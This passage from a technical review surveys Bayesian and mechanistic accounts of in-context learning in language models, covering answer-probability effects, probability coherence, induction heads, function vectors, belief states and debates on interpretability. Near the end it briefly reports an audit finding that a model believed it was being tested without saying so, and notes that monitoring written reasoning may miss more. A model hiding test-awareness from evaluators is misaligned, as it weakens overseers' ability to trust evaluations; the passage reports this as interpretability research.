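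That verdict uses a demanding definition, which requires a learner to keep its error low however the distribution of inputs changes. A Bayes predictor can fail this standard too, as the two-point predictor does on a coin of bias 0.6. The models' losses to a decision tree are harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account, since the ideal predictor can't lose on average over tasks from its own prior. But strings of artificial symbols are rare in ordinary text, so the models' prior may be a poor one for these tasks. The study limits the account's reach but doesn't contradict it. It tested four models from 2023 and 2024, none of them reasoning models.

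### When likely answers are easier

On the Bayesian account, a model combines the evidence in a question with a prior over answers. It should therefore do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with how common the answer is.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) confirmed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are more accurate when the correct answer is a more probable piece of text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. GPT-4 also decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the message was a likely sentence and in 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The size of the number alone doesn't explain the counting errors, because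 the original experiments compared common numbers with slightly smaller and slightly larger ones.

By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer).

The prior affects the answer only when the model's count is uncertain, because a perfect count would give every wrong answer a likelihood of zero. Suppose a list has 29 letters and the model's rough count fits 29 twice as well as 30, but 30 is ten times as common in text. The posterior odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of 30, the wrong answer.

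The result therefore supports part of the account, since the model behaves as if it had a prior from its training text, as a Bayes predictor would. But an ideal predictor with unlimited computation would have no trouble counting to 29, so the errors come from a limit on computation that the ideal theory leaves out.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which has more room to compute before it answers. o1 did much better than its predecessors, particularly on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming acronyms from the second letter of each word. But the probability of the answer still affected its performance. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer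 was unlikely. These 2024 figures are weak evidence of how often the models of 2026 make such mistakes.

### Inconsistent probability judgements

Language models can also state probabilities in words, and those statements should be consistent with one another. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that the statements were often inconsistent, and that they deviated from probability theory in ways that resembled people's errors. They consider this compatible with the Bayesian account, because the errors could arise if a model does implicit Bayesian inference but bases each judgement on a small number of samples. The same explanation has been proposed for how people judge probabilities.

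A simpler reason for caution is that the Bayesian account is about the probabilities a model gives to the next token, whereas a stated probability is text that the model generates. People's probability judgements are often inconsistent, so an ideal predictor of human writing would produce inconsistent ones too. A model could also give consistent answers because it is good at arithmetic, whether or not its token probabilities are Bayesian.

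Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, carried out a related test on seven models of 2026, using hidden facts that a model had to infer from records. For example, a prompt might list how often a news source had been right before. In separate conversations, Potash asked how likely a new report was to be true, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the report was to be true if the source was careful or careless. By the law of total probability,

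P(true) = P(careful) × P(true | careful) + P(careless) × P(true | careless).

A model might give a probability of 0.6 that the source is careful, 0.9 that the report is true if the source is careful, and 0.5 that it is true if the source is not. Its direct answer for the probability that the report is true should then be 0.74. An answer of 0.80 would be inconsistent by 0.34 on the log-odds scale that Potash uses.

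GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by only 0.08 and 0.12 on average, or less than 2 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 averaged 0.26, and Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 0.37. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate persistent inconsistencies from those that depend on phrasing. Gemini's inconsistencies largely persisted across wordings, while GLM's were mostly due to phrasing, so averaging several of GLM's answers would reduce them. Even GPT-6.1 Sol had a small persistent inconsistency, mainly on questions that described the evidence with words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

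On the simpler synthetic problems, all seven models were nearly consistent when the prompt gave every probability. But across all the questions, which also included chains of linked claims, DeepSeek V4-Pro's persistent inconsistency was larger when the prompt gave every probability than when it described the evidence in words. Inconsistency was greatest when a model had to put its own numbers on verbal evidence and then combine several linked claims. On those questions, the average reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Models that reasoned longer were not more consistent. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while Gemini, GLM and Grok 4.7 used between 4,400 and 7,200.

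## Evidence from inside the networks

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing predictions, which can't show how a network arrives at them. To find out, researchers read the network's activations, or they see what changes when they disable parts of it or copy activations from one run into another.

### One forecast, several ways to compute it

Suppose a Markov chain has three symbols and a uniform prior over its transition probabilities, and the sequence so far is a, b, a, c, a, b, b, a. The symbol b has followed a twice, c has followed a once, and a has never followed itself. The Bayes predictor adds one to each count, so its forecast for the next symbol is 3/6 for b, 2/6 for c and 1/6 for a.

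A network could look back for earlier occurrences of *a* and average what came next. It could also summarise all the neighbouring pairs in the sequence and read off the part about *a*. Or it could store a long list of possible chains, weight each by its posterior probability and average their forecasts. Only this third method needs an explicit posterior. If the list is long enough, all three methods give practically the same forecast for every sequence, so comparing forecasts could not tell them apart.

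### Induction heads

Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute separate weighted sums in parallel. An induction head needs two layers. In the first, a head copies each token into the next position. The vector at the fourth position in the example then holds both that position's own token, c, and the previous token, a. In the second layer, the current token's query matches every position whose stored previous token is a. These positions hold b, c and b, and the head in this layer copies those tokens towards the output.

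*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that this circuit is the main source of in-context learning. Copying a single earlier continuation predicts random sequences poorly, but the head can also average over all the matches. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains with two or three states and found attention patterns that do this. The networks first gave every state equal probability, then predicted from how often each state had appeared, and then switched abruptly to predicting from how often each state had followed the current one. One-layer networks never made the last switch. The overall frequencies seem to have slowed learning, since networks learned faster from training data in which those frequencies carried no information, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

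A plain average over the matches gives 2/3 for b, 1/3 for c and zero for a, so the log loss is infinite if a comes next. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same circuit can avoid this. Many models put a special start token at the beginning of every input, and the head can also attend to that token. Suppose the start token's content is spread evenly over the three symbols and it gets three times the attention weight of a match, so the relative weights are 3, 1, 1 and 1. The start token then contributes 1/6 to every symbol and each match contributes 1/6 to one symbol, which gives 3/6 for b, 2/6 for c and 1/6 for a.

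If the prior adds α to the count of each of V symbols, the start token needs αV times the attention weight of a match. The prior then affects the forecast only through the amount of attention the start token receives, though that token carries no information. The network gives the Bayes forecast without representing a posterior over chains.

In chains with a longer memory, exact repeats of the context are rare. D'Angelo and colleagues show that the head can also use partial matches, because attention weights grow exponentially with the number of matching tokens. Suppose the last two tokens matter and each matching token multiplies the weight by 10. One full match, followed by b, has a weight of 100. Ten partial matches, two followed by b and eight by c, have a weight of 10 each. Ignoring positions with no match, the forecast is 120/200 = 0.6 for b and 0.4 for c. Without the full match, it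 would be 0.2 for b and 0.8 for c. The head relies on shorter contexts when longer ones are missing, much as older language models did using explicit rules.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on chains with five symbols, where each symbol depended on the previous two, and found the predicted attention patterns. When the probabilities for different contexts were independent, the networks came close to the Bayes predictor with or without a start token. In another experiment, contexts that ended in the same token had similar probabilities. The networks then gave more weight to matches on the most recent token than to matches on the older one, which makes sense under that prior. A hand-built network with two adjustable numbers did as well as the fully trained ones. The Bayes predictor has no simple formula in this case, so the researchers compared the networks with simpler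 counting rules, and the networks beat all of them.

### Averaging the whole sequence into one vector

Gibson and colleagues found a different circuit in the networks that had memorized their training chains. It first encodes each pair of neighbouring tokens as a vector. The second attention layer then averages these vectors over the whole sequence, without looking for matches. A feedforward block (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) combines the average with the current token to produce a forecast. The encoding has to be nonlinear, because if it placed the two tokens' vectors side by side, the average would record how often each token occurred but not which followed which.

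To test this account, Gibson and colleagues took the averaged vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it into the network while it processed a sequence from another. The network's forecasts then followed the first chain's probabilities. Linear readouts also suggested that the vector encodes the posterior over the training chains, not the transition counts. These results are much more direct evidence of a posterior than matching forecasts are.

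The same circuit can also generalize to new chains. Gibson and colleagues trained a minimal network, with only this mechanism, on many ten-state chains. When the averaged vector had about 100 dimensions, one for each possible transition, the network's forecasts approached the count-based forecasts of an induction head. A transformer whose second layer had to attend evenly to every position could also approach them.

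These two circuits should differ in how well they handle more symbols. With 100 symbols, a summary of all the transitions would need about 10,000 numbers. An induction head leaves the transitions in the context and retrieves only those that start with the current symbol. Knowing a network's mechanism can therefore help predict where it will fail, even when its current forecasts don't show which mechanism it uses.

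### Gradient descent on a model inside the activations

Researchers have proposed that, given a regression prompt, the network trains a small linear model as it reads the examples. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows how one attention layer can carry out one step of this training. The small model exists only in the activations, so the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

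Suppose the prompt has N examples, each an input xᵢ with an answer yᵢ, and the small model predicts Wx. One step of gradient descent on its squared error changes W by

ΔW = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)xᵢᵀ,

where η sets the size of the step. If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

This is a weighted sum of the answers, in which an example gets more weight the better its input lines up with the new one. Attention can compute it with the example inputs as keys, the new input as the query and the answers as values. The construction requires linear attention, which omits the usual step that makes the weights positive and sum to one.

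The layer also subtracts from each example's answer the part that the small model already explains, so the next layer can take another step on what remains. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and η is 0.2. After one, two and three layers, W is 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the prediction is 3, 4.5 and 5.25. The right answer is 6, and each layer halves the error.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent. With enough examples, the prediction from that step is also close to the Bayes forecast for Gaussian tasks. Ridge regression, the Bayes predictor in that case, multiplies Xᵀy by the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I. If the coordinates of the inputs are independent with variance 1, XᵀX is roughly N times the identity matrix, so ridge regression roughly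 divides Xᵀy by N + σ². One gradient step with the right η does the same, so gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference for these tasks.

It is much less clear that language models work this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the supporting experiments trained networks on prompts of the same kind as the test prompts, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. They also show that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and LLaMA-7B's actual matrices are nowhere near that sparse. The sparsity objection is weaker than it looks, because rotating the coordinates of the activations would fill in the zeros without changing the computation.

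They also object that the factor η/N builds the number of examples into the weights, although a language model accepts prompts of any length. Ordinary attention weights sum to one, which could supply the division by N, but ordinary attention is not linear. (An earlier construction by Akyürek and colleagues is more complicated and needs several operations to imitate one gradient step on a single example.)

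Shen and colleagues' argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a batch of examples averages over them, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied. This rules out exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, though approximate equivalence could still hold. Order effects likewise rule out an exactly Bayesian treatment of exchangeable data. Shen and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B's own weights on the examples and found that this changed its output probabilities differently than prompting did. That is evidence against the claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the model. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the network fits a small model within its activations, because fine-tuning the network's weights would not reproduce that process.

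### Function vectors and what happens without them

A function vector is a set of activations that represents the task in a prompt. Todd and colleagues (2024) devised a method for finding one, which Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They recorded each attention head's average output over many prompts for the same task, then shuffled the answers in other prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. In the shuffled prompts, they replaced each head's output in turn with its recorded average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function-vector heads are those with the largest effect, and the sum of their average outputs is the function vector. In most of the models, adding this vector a third of the way through the network recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

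Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads of each type. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction behaviour, so an experiment that disables induction heads can easily disable some function-vector heads too. To prevent this, they spared the top 2% of one type when they disabled heads of the other. They disabled between 1% and 20% of all heads, replacing each one's output with its average, and tested the models on prompts with ten examples.

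| | Induction heads | Function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| When they appear, in 143,000 training steps | About step 1,000 | About step 16,000 |
| Usual place in the network | Early to middle layers | Slightly later layers |
| Loss of accuracy when disabled, above 1 billion parameters | About the same as for random heads | Much larger |
| Effect on the loss gap between early and late tokens, above 345 million parameters | Larger | Smaller |

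The method selects function-vector heads for their help with such tasks, but accuracy was measured on 19 tasks that were different from the 26 used for selection, so the result is not circular. The pattern did depend on model size, since disabling either type of head had a similar effect in the smallest model.

Induction heads may still be necessary during training. Accuracy began to rise when they appeared, long before function-vector heads did, and many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads. They suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps networks learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Disabling induction heads during training could test this.

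The last row of the table explains much of the disagreement with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token than on the 50th. This measure is closer to the broad definition of in-context learning and to the log-loss theories, while few-shot accuracy is closer to how people use prompts. Yin and Steinhardt found that the two measures depend on different heads, so a theory that predicts average loss well might still fail to account for few-shot performance.

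The loss gap can also be misleading. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* notes that disabling most other heads in small models seemed to improve in-context learning. Suppose the loss is 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th. If disabling a head raises these to 3.5 and 2.9, the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.6 even though both predictions are worse.

In Gibson and colleagues' small networks, a function vector appears to be something like the network's posterior over tasks. But the method used for language models averages activations over many prompts for one known task, so it can show that the vector identifies the task but not that it represents uncertainty. A posterior would have to take intermediate values when the examples fit two tasks equally well.

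### Posteriors in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for intermediate values of this kind in small transformers trained on hidden Markov models. A belief state is the posterior over the source's current hidden state, and each new token updates it by Bayes' rule. If there are three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For one source, the possible belief states form a fractal.

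Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the belief state from the network's 64 activations, and the same fractal appeared in a flat slice through the activations. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression to only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input, so the regression had not imposed the expected shape.

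Another of their sources produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a network has to remember it to predict the third. Two belief states can therefore give the same next-token forecast but different forecasts for later tokens. In the trained network, distances between activations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and followed differences between next-token forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). The information was spread over several layers, and no single layer contained all of it.

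These networks learned one fixed source in training, so their belief states are not posteriors over tasks. Finding a posterior in a network also doesn't show how the network calculates it, and Shai and colleagues say they did not test for a circuit that carries out Bayesian updates. Good forecasts don't require a linear representation of belief states, since a hand-built network predicts the three-bit source perfectly without one.

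In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a one-layer transformer arrives at such a posterior. Bayes' rule updates the posterior one token at a time, but attention processes all earlier tokens at once. They calculated that the best attention can do under this restriction is to start from the prior and add a separate correction for each token. This correctly predicted the trained network's attention pattern. For one source, each step further back should multiply a token's attention weight by 0.55, and the measured weights closely agreed.

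Adding a separate correction for each observation doesn't give the same result as Bayes' rule. In the coin example with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, a single 1 raises the posterior probability of bias 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. Adding that correction twice for two 1s would give 1.1, which is impossible for a probability, and the true posterior is 0.94. The activations after attention also formed a fractal that differed from the true one, and the feedforward block then transformed it into a close match. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted parts of the mechanism before examining them, using the theory of the ideal predictor and a known limit of the architecture.

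### Inference one layer at a time

In a deeper network, the information one layer extracts can determine what the next layer extracts. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) treat each layer as taking a measurement of the hidden source. The function vector accumulates the results, and the feedforward blocks use them to determine the next measurement. For a fair comparison, they gave deep and shallow networks the same total number of measurements.

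Their theory predicts that the benefit of depth depends on the prior. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the uncertainty left after a measurement does not depend on its result. The best measurements can therefore be chosen in advance, and a single layer can take them all at once. In their experiments, deep and shallow networks did about equally well on these tasks.

The other prior arranges 256 possible tasks as the leaves of a tree with eight levels of branching. At each branching point, the sign of one coordinate determines which branch to take. A deep network can measure the first sign, follow the correct branch and measure the next. Only eight of the 255 branching points lie on the path to any one task, but a one-layer network's measurements have to be fixed before the path is known. It can combine all the coordinates on a level into one measurement, but this weakens the signal,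 and in this setting noise hides everything below about the third level. The deep network can follow the path down to about the sixth level.

The deep networks had lower error than the best one-layer strategy Raj and Reddy could find, but higher error than a strategy that followed the path exactly. To test the mechanism, Raj and Reddy recorded which measurements a network chose for one task and forced it to use them for another. The error rose sharply if the tasks' paths separated near the top of the tree and the swap began in an early layer, but hardly changed if the tasks were close together or the swap came late, as one would expect if earlier results determine later measurements.

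Raj and Reddy mostly used linear attention in this work, but they also found a benefit from depth with ordinary attention. Their main result connects the two levels of explanation more closely than matching forecasts can, because one can predict from the prior what kind of network will perform well and how its computation will be divided among its layers.

### How far this goes in large language models

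The best evidence from language models concerns function vectors. Some attention heads carry information about the task, and models of up to 7 billion parameters lose much of their few-shot accuracy when these heads are ablated. This result identifies some important parts of the network but doesn't explain how the model turns examples into a function vector or how later layers use it. Gibson and colleagues have worked out a full circuit of this kind only for small networks trained on Markov chains. The ablations also used short prompts and fairly simple tasks, so the results may not apply to a current model that reasons at length or learns from a long document.

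Belief states are even harder to find in language models. Shai and colleagues studied sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, they expect a full posterior to need more dimensions than the activations have, so a model could hold only a compressed version.

These mechanisms are mostly alternatives to one another rather than to the information-theoretic accounts. An induction head with a start token gives the Bayes forecast for one family of chains, an averaged summary approximates that forecast in another way, and a gradient step comes close to it for Gaussian regression. A mechanism conflicts with the theory only where its forecasts differ from those of the Bayes predictor. For example, an induction head without smoothing gives zero probability to a symbol to which the Bayes predictor gives positive probability. Researchers can then measure the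 error against the Bayes predictor and explain it by examining the circuit.

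## Does understanding require a compact description?

Researchers could describe the circuits in the last section in a few sentences because the networks had learned simple sources, such as Markov chains with a handful of symbols. A language model has learned far more, and Lillicrap and Kording give a general reason to doubt that anyone will describe such a network briefly. If they are right, any short theory of a language model must be rough. The Bayes predictor looks like such a theory because its rule fits on one line, but the rule also needs a prior.

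### Why a network that knows a lot should be hard to summarise

A player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following three rules, although there are 255,168 possible games. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the rules for playing Go well have a heavy tail, meaning that after learning any small number of them, a player could still improve a lot by learning the rest. People have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, mostly without success.

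They partly blame the number of possible games. With 800 moves and 100 plausible choices at each, there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonable games of Go, so ruling out half of them hardly helps. Picking out one game takes about 5,315 bits, and halving the number of games reduces that by one bit. But a game can have a vast number of possible plays and still have a short winning strategy. In Nim, where players take objects from heaps, the strategy is to leave heaps whose sizes, written in binary, have an even number of 1s in every column. This works for any number of heaps.

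A program that fits on a page could in principle play Go perfectly by following every line of play to the end and choosing a move that does best against every reply. But no computer could finish running it. Lillicrap and Kording want a compact way to judge a position immediately, without such a search. So a useful description has to be both short and practical to run, much like the programs with a time limit that Finzi and colleagues considered.

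Their argument from knowledge is stronger. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody could derive these facts from a general principle. People also recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object, and Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that a person's knowledge of their own language takes up about 1.5 megabytes, or 12 million bits. Any system that uses such facts has to store them somewhere, so a complete description of the system can't be short.

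Evidence from 2019 was consistent with this. Researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people still couldn't understand the compressed networks.

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that compactness has so far been necessary for "what we would call a meaningful understanding", but they allow that people may find ways to reason about systems without a compact description. Chess may offer an example. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim had grandmasters learn concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by solving puzzles, with no verbal explanation. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they explicitly understood some of the ideas, though it was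 hard to tell how fully. If this counts as understanding, then understanding doesn't always require a list of rules. But the grandmasters learned only a few selected concepts, far less than everything AlphaZero does.

### The training recipe and the comparison with gases

According to Lillicrap and Kording, people do understand the short code that defines and trains the network. Someone who knows this code can build variants for other problems, whereas the weights of a finished network are of little use beyond the task it already performs. A full account therefore includes both compact principles and a large body of data that nobody can compress. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists likewise concentrate on how the brain develops and learns.

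Temperature, pressure and a few other variables are enough to predict and control how a gas behaves, even though nobody can list the state of every atom in it. Lillicrap and Kording think comparing brains to gases is misleading. The atoms in a gas are identical and interchangeable, and they quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that in effect goes back to the animal's birth. Their more basic reason is that a brief model of the brain can't perform a task that depends on facts no one can state briefly, because it has to leave those facts out.

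This second reason is sound, but it applies only to descriptions meant to replace the system. The gas laws, for example, are useful without giving the path of each atom. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a simplified model could be useful for a limited purpose, such as predicting eye movements. Their argument rules out a short description that could replace a language model, but not short laws about the model's average loss.

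### A theory that leaves out the details on purpose

Simon and colleagues argue that laws of this kind are already emerging. They think the main obstacle is complexity rather than missing information. Anyone who trains a network can record every weight, activation and gradient, and the equations that govern training are known exactly. But those equations involve billions of interacting numbers, and no one has found a simple description of the data. Physicists handle similar difficulties by taking limits. For example, the ideal gas law is derived for infinitely many particles, yet it accurately describes real gases in finite containers.

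They call the theory they have in mind learning mechanics and set seven requirements for it. It should be fundamental, starting from the actual equations of training, and mathematical. It should be predictive, making claims that simple experiments can check, and comprehensive, covering the training process, internal representations and final weights together. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers, and humble about where it stops working.

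Their evidence comes from several kinds of research. Some simplified networks have exact solutions, which show, for example, that training tends to pick up the strongest patterns in the data first. Very wide networks are also easier to analyse, because their neurons can be described collectively rather than one by one. Test loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and network size. Rules for adjusting the learning rate to a network's width let engineers tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. Finally, image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

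Another of their examples is a coarse law that can be used without knowing what the network has learned. Near a minimum of the loss where the curvature is h, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. Suppose η is 0.1. If h is 19, the factor is −0.9, so the weight overshoots but ends up closer. If h is 21, the factor is −1.1, and the weight moves further away with every step. The weight stops converging when h reaches 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train typical networks with the whole dataset at each step, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays near it. Theorists can largely explain why the curvature stops there, but they can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

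The work on wide networks also partly answers the objection that each cell may be unique. The neurons in a layer start out as random draws from one distribution, so a theory can describe them all by describing that distribution. But training changes the distribution, and in a network that has learned about balloons, the distribution presumably becomes as complicated as what the network has learned.

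Simon and colleagues are sympathetic to information-theoretic accounts of learning, including those that treat it as compression, and expect one of this kind to be right. But they object that these accounts don't explain how the architecture and training process achieve the compression, or what makes it succeed or fail. The Bayes predictor doesn't explain this either. The optimality proof is the same for Feder and Urbanke's two-layer networks, which failed to discover the hidden table, as for their eight-layer networks, which succeeded.

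Critics doubt that learning mechanics will be much use. They say that most of its successes explain things engineers had already noticed, and that even its best practical result, the rules for learning rates, could have come from experiments or very simple models. They also point out that a theory of coarse statistics could not be used to audit a particular network, because it would not reveal which algorithm the network has learned. Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning. They reply that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but that theories of smaller parts can be useful before then.

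Some critics think this poor record with frontier models, the most capable ones, shows that the field lacks a theory of data. Others answer that a theory of data wouldn't be enough, because what a system learns from a text also depends on the system. Simon and colleagues say the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a model learns it.

### Where reverse-engineering stands

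The more ambitious alternative is to work out a trained model's full mechanism. This was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted over the past year towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. A complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better.

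Several of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. The company also needs to investigate cases of misbehaviour. The change is therefore evidence that full reverse-engineering is slow, but not that it is impossible. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and others describe it as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

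Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, allowed a rough test of whether a readable description can reproduce a model's performance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features, which people then try to interpret. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the autoencoder's version replaced a language model's activations at one layer, the model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. This is expected if knowledge has a heavy tail, since the parts that a description leaves out are still valuable. The estimate is about two years old and relies on extrapolated scaling laws.

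Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to write these descriptions and another to reconstruct the activations from them. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Even a faithful description would report only what information the activations contain, not how the model computed it.

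In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, is much more optimistic about mechanisms. He thinks many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that a typical neuron does several unrelated jobs. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses examined have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He also trained an improved version of an early image-recognition network and says he mostly understands it. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording thought no one could say that much about such networks.

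He calls this a working hypothesis. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) relays the view of Chris Potts of Stanford University that it is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be about right, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still understand very little about how the neurons together produce an answer.

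A description can be readable without being compact. If a model has a million neurons and each needs a ten-word label, the labels alone come to ten million words. Such a catalogue could still be very useful, since steering a model or detecting harmful text doesn't require a short description of the whole model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods could. For detecting harmful text, neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

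### A short rule and a long prior

Applying the Bayes predictor's averaging rule requires a list of the possible sources and their prior probabilities. For coins with uniformly distributed biases, both can be written in one more line. For text, the prior has to include grammar, facts, writing styles and the range of things people ask for, and it has to make "balloon" likely after "The clown handed the child a".

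The prior can't be simple if the predictor knows a lot. Suppose a simple program can extract a million bits of incompressible facts from a predictor by asking it a series of questions. A description of the predictor, together with that program, also describes the facts, so the predictor's description must be about a million bits long. The averaging rule takes up perhaps a few hundred of those bits, and nearly all the rest must describe the prior and its sources.

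The theory therefore moves the compactness problem into the prior without solving it. Lillicrap and Kording recommend this same split between a compact principle and incompressible data.

Jeon and colleagues start from a simple prior and let the predictor learn the rest from the training text. The rule and the prior are then both short, but the description also has to include the whole training text. This description is an idealised version of the training recipe, and it explains where the model's knowledge comes from without summarising any of it.

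Leaving the prior unspecified doesn't avoid the problem either, because any predictor, however bad, is the Bayes predictor for some prior. Its forecasts define a probability for every possible sequence, so we can treat them as a source and give that source a prior probability of 1. Saying that a model is Bayesian under some prior therefore rules out nothing until we restrict the prior. The martingale test, for example, depended on the restriction that the order of the data carries no information.

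Moving the problem could still be useful if the prior were a property of human text, because researchers could then study it once for all models. Simon and colleagues review evidence that different networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks improve, perhaps because they all reflect the same structure in the data. But how similar they appear depends on how one measures similarity. A network's effective prior also depends on more than its data, such as the network's size in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments.

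### What can be predicted without knowing the prior

Some predictions require only a rough idea of the prior, because a wrong prior that doesn't rule out any possible source often adds only a limited amount to the total loss. Suppose two Bayes predictors consider the same sources, and neither gives any source less than a thousandth of the probability the other gives it. Their total log losses on a sequence of any length then differ by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Over 10,000 tokens, that is about 0.001 bits per token. But in a prompt with five yes/no answers, perfect knowledge reduces the total loss by only 5 bits compared with guessing, so the 10-bit limit is too loose to be useful.

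With coins, too, the prior matters less as data accumulates. A uniform prior adds 1 to the count of each outcome, and a prior concentrated around fair coins might add 10. After seven heads in ten tosses, the forecasts for another head are 0.67 and 0.57. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, both are 0.70 to two decimal places. The plain frequency of heads, which uses no prior, is also 0.70. Forecasts that barely depend on the prior therefore give little evidence for the Bayesian account over its rivals.

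Understanding might sometimes require only a few coarse statistics of the prior. In Raventós and colleagues' regression problem, a list of 32,768 tasks with eight numbers each contains 262,144 numbers. According to Turnbull and Simon's explanation, a network that has learned only the simpler terms responds to the mean and covariance of the tasks, which take 44 numbers to specify. These statistics summarize the prior roughly as temperature and pressure summarize a gas. They are no longer enough once the network learns the more complicated terms.

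Nobody has found an equivalent summary for natural text. Simon and colleagues list as open problems which statistics of a dataset determine what a model learns from it, and whether a model with a few fitted numbers could capture those statistics. Some regularities of language are well established, such as Zipf's law, which says that word frequencies follow a power law. But no theory can yet reliably predict from the data and the architecture how fast a large model's loss will fall, so researchers have to measure the exponent of the power law that the loss follows.

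The information-theoretic formulas could rely on a measurement in the same way. The Bayes predictor's total regret equals the mutual information between the context and its source, so a curve of this information against context length would give the ideal average regret at every length, without a list of the sources. The curve is hard to obtain for real text because neither the sources nor the true probabilities are known.

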